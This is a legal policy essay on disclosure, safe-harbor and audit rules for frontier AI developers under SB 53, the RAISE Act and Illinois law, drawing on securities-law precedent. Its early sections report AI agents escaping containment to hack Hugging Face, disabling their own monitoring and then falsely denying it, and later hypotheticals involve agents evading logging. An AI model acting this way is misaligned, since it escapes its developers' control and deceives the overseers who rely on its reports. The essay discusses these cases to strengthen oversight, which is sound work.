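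The AI clause also makes fault easier for the state to establish. The shareholders in *Bondali* lost partly because they could show only that *some* Yum employees had seen the test results, not that the executives or the people who prepared the warnings had. Under SB 53, a company that reissues a passage on monitoring without asking its incident team whether the monitoring has failed would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The exemption should apply if nobody at the company detected the evasion despite a serious effort, which is a real possibility because a model that evades monitoring may leave little trace.

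### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Events of this general kind have already happened. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

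OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later, it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought the behavior could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

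These incidents do not show that OpenAI misled anyone. A claim under the doctrine would require that the company knew such an event had occurred and later described it as only possible. Publishing the incidents also makes later warnings less likely to mislead, because readers can learn what happened from the company itself. This differs importantly from Facebook's case, where journalists revealed the misuse. *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that the company also wanted SB 53 amended to "expand safeguards".

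### Incidents far below the catastrophic threshold

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack because it defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. An agent can break into another company's systems without causing death, injury or catastrophic harm, and without deceiving its developer in a way that shows *materially increased* catastrophic risk.

An incident that a developer doesn't have to report can still make its public statements misleading. The reporting rule covers events that state officials need to hear about within days, while the false-statement clause concerns what readers would conclude from the developer's words. Nothing in the statute ties materiality to the reporting threshold, though a developer might argue that anything below the threshold is immaterial by definition.

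The harder problem is showing that the April system card was misleading about *catastrophic risk from the developer's models*. In the invented example, an agent ran without logging for six hours and harmed no one. The attorney general would have to connect that episode to a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the statute's catastrophic scale. The attorney general would need expert witnesses to do this, and the developer would call its own experts in response.

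The clause also covers statements about the developer's *management* of catastrophic risk, and most claims under the doctrine would have to rely on that phrase. The attorney general would then need to show that monitoring is one of the ways the developer manages catastrophic risk, and the developer probably acknowledges this in its framework. The remaining question would be whether a reasonable reader would care that the monitoring had failed. The size of the harm matters much less here, because a safeguard can fail completely even when nothing dangerous happens.

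This approach works only for incidents that defeat a safeguard against catastrophe, such as monitoring, containment or the protection of model weights. It would not work for an agent that deletes a customer's files because it misinterpreted an instruction, unless the developer had described controlling such mistakes as part of managing catastrophic risk. If the agent ran on a model smaller than a frontier model, the attorney general might also have to prove that the safeguard protected against frontier models.

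If agents evade monitoring often enough for everyone to know about it, the Second Circuit's reasoning also lets developers argue that the risk has become as ordinary as unsold clothing, and that a bare warning would therefore mislead nobody. Developers would then have less to fear from leaving out their own failures as failures became more common across the industry, although a safety law should have the opposite effect.

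### A rule on past events

A legislature could avoid much of this argument by requiring the missing fact directly. The rule could read:

> If a frontier AI framework or transparency report describes an event as something that could happen, the developer shall state in the same passage whether an event of that kind, harmful or not, has happened with any of its models outside a test designed to cause it. If one has, the passage shall also state when it happened and what resulted. The developer shall correct this information within 30 days of learning that it is wrong.

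New York's regulator could perhaps adopt a similar rule under its rulemaking power. The table shows how the draft would apply to statements the invented developer might publish after its agent evaded monitoring in March.

| What the developer publishes | False-statement clause | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| "A model could evade our monitoring." | Probably misleading | Violation |
| The same sentence with a general disclaimer | Uncertain | Violation |
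| "Models have evaded our monitoring and could again." | Probably lawful | Violation, because it gives no date or result |
| "An agent did so for six hours in March, without causing harm, and it could happen again." | Lawful if complete | Complies |
| Nothing about evading monitoring | Probably lawful | Does not apply |

The draft deals well with disclaimers and with Alphabet's defense that it had fixed the problem, because an event has still happened even if the developer has fixed its cause. It also sets no minimum level of harm, so if a framework described agents breaking out of containment as a possibility, the developer would have to disclose a case like the Hugging Face hack even though it didn't count as a critical safety incident.

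The rule's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a developer could avoid it by deleting the warning. SB 53 limits this for monitoring, because the framework has to cover models that circumvent oversight, but a developer could drop other warnings that no topic on the list requires. It might be better for the regulator to name the events that every developer must address, such as evading monitoring, escaping containment and gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. A fixed list would also stop a developer from describing an event so narrowly that nothing of "that kind" has ever happened. For example, a developer that warned only that "a model could evade our monitoring in order to build a weapon" could answer no, despite the six hours in March.

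Frequent minor events are a smaller problem. If agents trip a monitoring rule 400 times a month, a list of 400 dates would make the one serious case hard to find. The regulator could let developers report totals and describe only the most serious events individually. Developers could still redact details that would show attackers how to repeat the evasion.

The rule's place in the statute would also affect how strict it is. If the Legislature put it in SB 53's subdivision on false statements, the good-faith exemption would protect a developer that made a reasonable search but missed an incident. If the Legislature put it among the required contents of frameworks and transparency reports, the same developer could face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". Since some evasions will go undetected, the Legislature should either extend the exemption to the new rule or require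 developers to disclose only what a reasonable search would find.

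## Rules that protect or require specific disclosure

A rule on past events would make developers disclose one kind of fact. Securities law also has two broader rules meant to make companies' disclosures specific. A 1995 statute protects a company from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if it published specific warnings with them. An SEC rule discourages companies from filling their annual reports with risks that any business could face. The AI statutes don't reward developers for being specific, and only New York's expressly requires detail.

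### The safe harbor for forecasts

Companies risk being sued when forecasts they publish are wrong. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, Congress hoped in 1995 to encourage companies to publish more forecasts by making clear when private plaintiffs could not sue.

The resulting *safe harbor*, the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, covers *forward-looking statements*. These include financial projections, management's plans for future operations, and the assumptions behind them. A company is not liable for such a statement in a private lawsuit if any one of these conditions holds:

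- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the outcome materially different.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The plaintiff cannot prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

Because one condition is enough, good warnings can protect even a forecast that the chief executive knows is false. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the 1995 congressional report on the bill, which says that courts applying the first condition should examine only the warnings, not the speaker's state of mind. The rationale is presumably that readers who know the real dangers can discount the forecast themselves.

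The safe harbor does not apply to forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Congress gave no reason in the statute, but investors at that stage have no record of earlier forecasts by which to judge the company. A company also loses the protection for three years after certain convictions or government orders over securities fraud. The safe harbor covers only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still sue.

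### How courts treat boilerplate

Baxter International, a maker of medical products, forecast that its 2002 revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens." It repeated the forecast until July, when disappointing results sent its shares from $43 to $32. Shareholders alleged that Baxter had not disclosed several problems, including a sterility failure that had cost it more than $10 million.

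Baxter had published a long list of things that could go wrong, such as interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and the decisions of regulators. The trial judge thought this was enough and dismissed the suit. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, revived it in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004). Judge Frank Easterbrook started from two principles that both sides accepted: boilerplate warnings don't protect a company, but a company doesn't have to predict what will actually go wrong.

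The company must point to the main risks it faces when it makes the forecast. Baxter's list mentioned some of its own products, so it wasn't pure boilerplate. But if that were enough, Easterbrook wrote, any company could list its lines of business, say that each might have problems, and escape liability even when it could see a disaster coming. Baxter had also left its warnings unchanged after the sterility failure and after it closed some low-cost plants. Without more evidence, the court could not tell whether the listed risks had ever been the important ones.

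Easterbrook had little praise for the statute, because a company needs the safe harbor only when its disclosures are false or incomplete, and a plaintiff can then always argue that the warnings were incomplete too. He said a more helpful warning might, for example, give a range of 8% to 18% around the growth forecast, but concluded that the law does not require such a warning. Too much detail could also hurt shareholders. If Baxter had explained how it fixed the sterility problem, its rivals could have used the solution for free.

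Some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting after *Asher*, because plaintiffs could more easily obtain internal documents before a judge ruled on the warnings. About two years later, Paul, Weiss reported that the feared demise of the safe harbor had not happened.

The Second Circuit considered a vaguer warning in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). In May 2001, American Express reported losing $182 million in the first quarter on high-yield debt, such as junk bonds. It expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". Several pages later, it warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". In July it announced another loss of $826 million.

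In the opinion on FindLaw, the court held that the warning was too vague. The warning named the right kind of debt, but an investor could have guessed that, and the same report attributed the first-quarter losses to deterioration that was already happening. Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* (2010) advised companies that their warnings must fit the specific risk.

Despite its poor warning, American Express won under the safe harbor because the shareholders had not shown that an executive *actually knew* the forecast was false. The shareholders relied on a newspaper account in which executives learned in early May that the portfolio was worse than they had thought. But according to that account, when the chief executive asked how much worse, a colleague said that they didn't know enough to give even a range.

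### Why the AI statutes should not copy the safe harbor

Adopting the actual-knowledge condition from the securities safe harbor would weaken the AI statutes. Their good-faith exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest, so a developer that carelessly predicts its safeguards will work can violate the law. The securities safe harbor would protect the same developer as long as no executive knew the prediction was false, which gives executives a reason not to check it.

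The AI statutes' good-faith exemption is closer to what supporters of the securities safe harbor originally wanted. Easterbrook recounts that they favored a version modeled on an older SEC rule, which protected any forecast with a reasonable basis and didn't require warnings. Requiring cautionary language was part of a compromise with legislators who wanted no safe harbor at all. The AI statutes don't require it, so a developer that writes "we expect our safeguards to be adequate" can qualify for the exemption on the same terms as one that publishes its test results and their weaknesses.

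There is also less reason to protect a framework than a forecast. Baxter called its forecasts "commitments", which Easterbrook found strange because no company can force customers to buy its products. An AI developer, however, can keep most of the promises in its framework, because it decides whether to run a test or delay a release. It has a good claim to protection for an honest prediction about what a model will do, but a much weaker one for a promise about its own conduct.

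### The SEC's rule on generic risks

The SEC has tried for years to make companies write specific risk factors. An older rule, reproduced by the legal-education program UTCLE, told companies not to "present risks that could apply to any issuer". By 2020 the successor rule, Item 105, only discouraged them from doing so, according to the law firm Jones Day (2020).

The SEC amended Item 105 that year because it was concerned that risk-factor sections were getting longer and that many were generic, JD Supra reports. Companies now have to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, a change the SEC hoped would focus them on what reasonable investors care about. They must group the risks under relevant headings and put generic ones at the end, under "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 105,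 as published on FindLaw, also requires a concise explanation of how each risk affects the company.

According to National Law Review, the rule was meant to reduce generic risk factors and perhaps shorten the section. But a company can keep its generic warnings and comply by putting them where the rule requires. Under *Asher*, boilerplate earns a company no credit, but adding it to a good warning doesn't forfeit the safe harbor. A lawyer who isn't sure which risks a court will later consider important therefore has good reason to list them all. In this way, the safe harbor encourages some of the padding that Item 105 discourages.

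### AI risks in annual reports

More companies now write about AI in the annual reports covered by these rules. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Of the 385 matches the researchers checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

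The growth is weak evidence of quality. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section describing their business, and the average company had only 2.7 different sentences on AI risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that legal risks were the most common, followed by competitive ones. They also found that boilerplate was common among both technology giants and ordinary companies, citing Meta's warning that "there can be no assurance" that AI will benefit its business.

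The researchers did not measure how much of the text was boilerplate, so the study can't show whether the 2020 amendments helped. Earlier studies they review found that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but scholars disagree about whether they wrote anything more useful.

None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Alphabet, which have all published safety frameworks on that subject (Alphabet's through Google DeepMind). The omission and the frameworks can be consistent, because an annual report has to cover only what is material to investors. The public would therefore probably learn little about catastrophic risk from better enforcement of Item 105.

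### "Approaches" in California, "in detail" in New York

The AI statutes address specificity by prescribing what the framework must contain. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

Both changes in wording favor disclosure. A company can describe its approach to outside testing with a statement of philosophy, such as "we value independent perspectives", while "handles" suggests that it must explain what it does. The words "in detail" also help the state, though New York doesn't say how much detail is enough.

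California nearly had a stronger rule. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the July 2025 bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", along with the degree to which outsiders could reproduce their assessments. It would also have required them to set a schedule, in days, for reporting on the risks of internal use. The drafters had simplified these requirements by September, according to the Legislature.

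New York's wording may still help California, because most developers will probably publish one framework for both states. SB 53 requires a company to comply with whatever framework it publishes, so if New York's law leads a company to name a test it will run before every release, California can enforce that promise too. A company could avoid this by publishing a separate, less detailed framework for California, but it would then have to explain why.

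New York's "in detail" requirement applies to the framework but not to the transparency report on each model, for which both states require only "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. A developer could therefore explain its tests at length in the framework and then give the results in one sentence in the report.

### How specific published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most thorough recent assessment, found that most frameworks leave out the details an outsider would need to check them. For the paper, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They gave less credit for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

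These figures do not mean that the median framework is 18% specific. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many of them concern governance or whether a company considers a risk at all. The results on numerical thresholds are more relevant here:

- *When a model becomes dangerous.* Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. Most used terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".
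- *When safeguards against misuse are good enough.* No company scored above 10%. None had committed to a figure such as letting fewer than 1% of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, succeed.

Some companies were more precise on particular points. OpenAI defined one threshold for AI that improves itself as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its models. Naver, a South Korean company, said it would evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Much of the vagueness is a choice, since a framework that combined the best answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

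A company may also become less specific. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, then in July 2025 released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, released in August, omitted the thresholds. This doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but keeping them in a binding framework would have been very inconvenient for the company.

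The scores are also limited because they reflect what companies wrote, not what they did, and because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that the researchers scored. In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but the researchers assessed the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the newer document, as the document's name suggests, the legal duty covers the less comprehensive of the two.

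### A vague threshold and a precise one

Consider two ways for a developer to write the same threshold for biological weapons:

- *Vague:* "We will add safeguards before release if a model gives meaningful uplift to novices."
- *Precise:* "Before each release, 60 volunteers with no training in biology will plan a harmless stand-in task of 20 steps. Half will use the model and half only the internet. If the model group completes at least 1.5 times as many steps on average, we will not release the model until fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed."

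Suppose the internet group completes 8 steps on average. If the model group completes 13, the ratio is about 1.6 and the model is over the precise threshold. If the model group completes 11, the ratio is about 1.4 and the model is under it.

| What the developer does | Under the vague version | Under the precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the volunteer test | No clear breach | Breach, and a later claim of compliance is false |
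| Gets 1.6 and releases without new safeguards | Can argue that the uplift was not "meaningful" | Breach |
| Gets 1.4 and releases, and the model proves dangerous | The state can argue that the uplift was "meaningful" | No breach |
| Tests 58 volunteers because two drop out | No breach | Technical breach, though a claim of compliance is probably not *materially* false |
| Switches to a better test | No breach | Breach unless it amends its framework |

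The precise version is riskier for the developer in four of the five cases. In two of those, the developer deserves the extra risk because it skipped a test or ignored a bad result. In the other two, the law punishes it for something harmless or even helpful. The good-faith exemption does not protect the developer, since it covers false statements but not breaches of the framework.

Precision protects the developer only in the third case, after a disaster. A precise developer could then point to a number it had published beforehand, while a vague one would have to defend its reading of "meaningful" to people who know what happened next. That protection is valuable, but because it matters only if something terrible happens, most lawyers would probably still recommend the vague wording.

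### An exemption for specific statements

A legislature could change that advice by offering protection only to developers that are specific. The rule might read:

> (1) The good-faith exemption protects a statement about what a frontier model can do, or how well a safeguard works, only if the developer has published (A) the test behind the statement, the version tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the result; (B) before the test began, the result that would have changed the developer's decision; and (C) the main reasons it knows of why the test could be wrong. (2) A developer may depart from a measurable commitment in its framework if it does so in good faith, shows that the departure did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and publishes the departure and the reason for it within 30 days. (3) A developer may not use paragraph (2) for three years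 after a court finds that it violated this section.

Paragraph (1) borrows the idea of meaningful cautionary statements but lists what they must contain, so that courts have less trouble with the word "meaningful" than Easterbrook had. It keeps the existing requirement that a statement be honest and reasonable, so a lie would not be protected even if it came with good warnings. Paragraph (3) copies the three-year exclusion in the securities safe harbor.

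In the example, paragraph (2) would excuse the developer that tested 58 volunteers or adopted a better test, as long as it promptly said so, but not the one that released a model after a result of 1.6. A developer that skipped the test would struggle to show that it had not increased the risk, because it would have no test result.

The rule would be harsh on unsupported assurances. An executive might say in an interview that a model "cannot help a novice make a weapon", and honestly and reasonably believe it. If the claim is materially false and the company has published no test to support it, the company would have no defense. That may be too strict for unscripted remarks. For spoken forecasts, the U.S. Code sensibly lets a speaker refer listeners to a written document that contains the full warnings. An AI executive could likewise say that the company's system card explains the tests and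 their limits.

### How developers might game the exemption

A developer could set a precise threshold so high that no model would reach it. If the framework in the example required a ratio of 20 instead of 1.5, the threshold would be just as specific but almost useless. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge the same weakness in their scores, which give credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The exemption can't solve this without setting a safety standard, which both states have avoided. But outsiders could compare a ratio of 20 with other companies' numbers, which they can't do with a word like "meaningful".

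Another trick is to choose a reasonable threshold but test the model badly, for instance by trying only a few prompts. In SaferAI's assessment, five of the twelve frameworks gave no sign that their developers knew testers should match attackers' methods. The draft therefore requires developers to report how hard their testers tried. A developer could still exaggerate its efforts, but that would be a false statement about something investigators can check.

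The required warnings could also become boilerplate. Every system card might soon include "our tests may underestimate the model's abilities", which is true of all tests and gives readers no information about the ones the developer ran. Courts could apply *Asher* here. If the developer knew that its volunteers had only two hours with the model, it should disclose that in the warning.

Some developers would want to raise the threshold after seeing the result, for example from 1.5 to 1.7 when a model scores 1.6. Under the draft, they could still amend their frameworks, but they would lose the exemption for statements about that model because they had not published the new threshold before the test.

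Developers would sometimes have to redact dangerous test details, as both statutes already allow. The draft should let them give those details to the state and publish the rest. Otherwise, the most responsible companies would have to choose between security and legal protection.

The biggest weakness is that a developer may not need the exemption. A company that says only "we take biological risks seriously" loses nothing if the exemption stops covering that statement. Many companies want to tell investors about their prospects, so Congress could hope that a safe harbor would produce more forecasts. According to FindLaw, however, the SEC observed that companies did not respond by publishing more or better forecasts, perhaps partly because courts had not yet explained how the protection worked. AI developers have less to gain than those companies did, since publishing a number might delay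 their next release.

The exemption would therefore have to require a minimum level of detail. New York is better placed to set one, because its regulator could define "in detail" to mean that every capability threshold must include a test, a result and the action that follows. California's Legislature would first have to restore the detail requirement it removed in 2025.

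## Review by regulators and auditors before anyone sues

A requirement that frameworks be detailed has little effect if nobody reads them until something goes wrong. SEC staff routinely read company filings and write to the company when a passage is unclear or seems to break a rule. This exchange can improve the filing without anyone alleging a violation. The AI statutes don't provide for a similar process, although New York's regulator could probably create one by rule. Illinois has chosen annual audits instead.

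### How the SEC reviews a filing

The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes the steps:

1. *Selection.* The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires some review of every reporting company at least once every three years. Staff look at many companies more often and keep their selection criteria secret.
2. *Reading.* The filing goes to an office that specializes in the company's industry. Staff may read all of it, only the financial statements and related discussion, or only the passages on one topic.
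3. *Comment letter.* Staff can ask the company to explain a disclosure, revise it, or write something different in a future filing. The letter gives the names and phone numbers of the people who worked on it.
4. *Reply.* The company answers each comment in writing. It may defend its wording, and it can take a disagreement as high as the division's director.
5. *Revision or another round.* Often an explanation is enough. If not, the company amends the filing or staff send more comments.
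6. *Closing and publication.* Staff confirm in a letter that the review is complete. At least 20 business days later, they publish the comments and replies on EDGAR, the SEC's public database.

How much pressure a company faces to resolve the comments depends on the type of filing. A company that wants to sell new securities normally has to resolve the comments on its registration statement before the sale, so it has a strong reason to act quickly. An annual report is already public when the comments arrive, so a company that resists mainly risks embarrassment and closer attention.

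Most SEC reviews don't produce a comment letter. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, staff reviewed about 3,400 companies and wrote to roughly a quarter of them, according to Deloitte's *SEC comment letter industry insights and trends*. The number of exchanges about periodic filings fell from 1,485 in 2016 to 545 in 2021, then rose to 975 in 2024 (Jenkins 2026, *Corp Fin Comment Trends*). Deloitte attributes the 2021 low to a boom in new share offerings, which probably drew staff away from annual reports, and another fall in 2025 partly to staffing changes at the agency.

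The SEC's review system is under some strain in 2026. Staff said at a conference that they were about five months behind in posting comment letters, according to PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News* (2026). In May, the agency also proposed to cut disclosure duties for smaller companies, which would give staff less to comment on. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, notes that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed could then leave risk factors out of their periodic reports.

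### Whether comments improve the text

When SEC staff comment on risk factors, they mostly ask for more detail. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 200 randomly chosen letters and found that lack of specificity was the most frequent issue. Staff asked the company to add a risk in 57 letters, to remove qualifying language in 40, and to remove a risk in only seven.

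A letter can also influence companies that didn't receive it. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) examined year-to-year changes in the risk factors of companies that had received no letter. These companies changed more of their text if SEC staff had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the same industry.

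More change isn't necessarily better, so the researchers also removed wording common across the industry or the market and treated the rest as specific to the company. After staff sent the industry leader a letter, other companies wrote more of this specific text, and those that did were less likely to receive a comment on their next filing. But staff may question the leader about a danger that already worries the whole industry, in which case some of the other companies would have revised their warnings anyway.

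The 2018 boilerplate study is less encouraging. It covered 33,725 annual observations of companies, about 5% of which involved a letter on risk factors. Companies whose sentences shared more three-word phrases with others in their industry were less likely to get such a letter, though moving from the bottom quarter of companies to the top quarter on this measure lowered the probability by only about 0.5 percent. The SEC tells companies to tailor their warnings, so shared wording should have made a letter more likely. A likely reason it didn't is that reviewers who read one industry's filings all year come to regard its usual wording as normal. Judges seem to have a similar habit. In 144 lawsuits over forecasts, they were less likely to find warnings inadequate if the warnings were long and unspecific.

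The large accounting firms may add to this uniformity. A director at one firm told the researchers that it keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comments, and uses it to help clients write disclosures and estimate their chance of getting an SEC comment letter. Other companies can therefore learn from a published comment what investors need to know, or only which phrases attract the SEC's attention.

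Research on climate disclosures has the same ambiguity. *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures* examined SEC letters from 2021 and 2022 and found that companies afterwards wrote more about climate risk, and that the gap between their annual reports and their separate social-responsibility reports narrowed. But it measured disclosure by counting telltale word pairs, which can't show whether the new text helped anyone. Freedman and Park (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of SEC Oversight of Climate Change Disclosures*, assessed the content of revisions made after earlier letters and concluded that the revisions did not give investors enough useful information.

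Audit Analytics' *SEC Comment Letters Every Analyst Should Read* counted six cases in which SEC staff noticed that a company's later filing did not match what it had told them in an earlier review. Six is few compared with the thousands of exchanges between staff and companies, but the count includes only cases that staff caught.

Reviewers also have limited time. Mayew (2020) studied comments about companies' dealings with countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. Staff were more likely to have missed an error in the company's financial reporting when a letter raised that subject. Comments about other risk factors had no similar effect.

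The evidence suggests that comments get companies to write more, and sometimes to write more about themselves, but don't reliably produce useful disclosure.

### What the state agencies can ask

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries under SB 53, but the act does not expressly empower it to question a published framework. The office could still ask a developer what "appropriate methods" means, though the act doesn't require the developer to answer.

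California considered rules that would have made outside checking easier. The July 2025 draft would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who would also have enforced the law, according to the California Legislature's analysis. It would also have required developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their websites. The enacted law requires only the confidential summaries.

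Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. For published frameworks, that describes the law's aim better than its text. They also write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has much broader powers. Section 1429 of the rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate bill text) gives the office power to make rules and lets it consider new reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would make AI safer or more transparent. The section's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and the submission of frameworks to the office.

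Other parts of the act would make a review process easier to run. Each large frontier developer must name three contacts to receive inquiries from the office. Large developers must also pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the act. The office must consider forwarding incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state's attorney general where appropriate. Starting in 2028, it must also publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law.

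The act does not mention comment letters, and a developer could argue that section 1429 lets the office collect information but not criticize how a company writes. That argument seems weak, because SEC comments are themselves requests, and a rule requiring developers to answer the office's questions in writing looks like an ordinary reporting requirement. The office would have more trouble defending a rule that let it rewrite a framework, because the act lets the developer decide what commitments the framework contains.

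### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must audit the developer's compliance with the act and assess its *internal controls*, the routines a company uses to make sure it complies. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

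The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the report to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general. The act's obligations include the false-statement clause, so on its face the audit covers whether the developer has misled anyone about catastrophic risk.

California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards. In July 2025, an Assembly committee proposed adding annual audits to SB 53 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. New York's bill also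 called for an annual independent audit when it was introduced in 2025, but the rewritten act does not.

Transparency reports must still cover the role of outside evaluators, but California's July 2025 draft would also have required developers to report how much time and access the evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on what they could disclose. Without those details, readers can't easily tell whether the evaluators investigated a model for two months or watched a demonstration for an afternoon.

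The two-year difference between California's proposed start date and Illinois's matters because audits need standards as well as people. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to check revenue, but there is no equally settled method for checking whether a company tried hard enough to make a model misbehave. Early audits will probably be best at answering simple questions, such as whether a test took place.

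### What an auditor can find

Simple questions can still reveal a great deal. Suppose a framework promises that before every release the developer will run six biology tests on the final version of the model, and that two managers will approve the results. The system card reports that the model scored below the danger threshold on all six. Anyone who compares the two documents will find them consistent. An auditor with access to the company's records might discover that:

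- two of the tests ran on a version three weeks older than the one the company released;
- the staff ran another test four times and reported only the lowest score;
- the second manager approved the results a day after the release;
- an engineer logged an incident in which an agent switched off its monitoring, but nobody assessed whether the company had to report it.

An auditor could pick ten sentences from the system card and ask the company for the evidence behind each. If the company can't produce evidence for four of them, its process for checking public statements is poor, even if all ten turn out to be true. Outsiders couldn't see this weakness, and SEC-style comments would probably miss it too.

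Auditors can also miss problems. Ernst & Ernst audited Leston Nay's brokerage without discovering that only Nay could open his mail. An AI auditor would face a similar problem with a model that evades monitoring, because the logs the auditor needs would be missing. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. The audit is annual, so its findings may arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

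Audits are most limited when a company's framework is vague. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, an auditor can record what the company did but will rarely be able to call it a deviation. The company could then publish a clean audit report, which might reassure the public more than the facts justify. Comments from regulators' staff address this because staff can object to the vagueness itself. Ideally, a state would have both comments and audits, with comments first, so that auditors have definite commitments to check.

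### A comment process for AI frameworks

New York could start by requiring every large frontier developer to send its framework to the office and answer written questions about it. The SEC has to choose which of thousands of companies to review, but only about a dozen AI developers had published frameworks when SaferAI's researchers scored them. The office could therefore review every framework each year and again after a material change. It could also check a sample of transparency reports against the frameworks.

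Here is how some comments might look, with invented statements:

| What the developer published | What the office asks | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| "We evaluate relevant capabilities by appropriate methods." | Which tests do you use for biological weapons, and what result would delay a release? | Adds the tests and the result to the framework |
| "Independent experts review our assessments." | Your March system card mentions no outside review. Who reviewed that model, and for how long? | Admits that nobody did, and corrects the sentence |
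| A threshold for cyberattacks, redacted for public safety | How would this number help an attacker? | Restores the number but keeps the test questions secret |
| "Our safeguards stop almost all misuse," in a blog post | What is the basis for "almost all"? | Publishes the test results or withdraws the claim |

*The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) studies how SEC reviewers use statements that no law required when they oversee required filings. This approach would suit the oversight of AI developers, because they say so much in blog posts and interviews. According to Deloitte, SEC staff have also warned companies to have a basis for their claims about AI.

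The SEC divides its reviewers by industry, but the AI developers are all in one industry, so the office should divide the work by risk. A biologist would read every company's section on biological weapons, a security specialist would read every section on model weights, and someone who has run model evaluations would review the testing methods. A lawyer would check that the questions stay within the act. If ten such reviewers cost $3 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $300,000, or 0.06% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer.

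Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. The field is small, as shown by where contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now work. One member of its writing group is at California's Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. Staff who expect to work for a developer next year may review it too leniently, so the office would need conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before reviewers could join a company whose documents they had reviewed.

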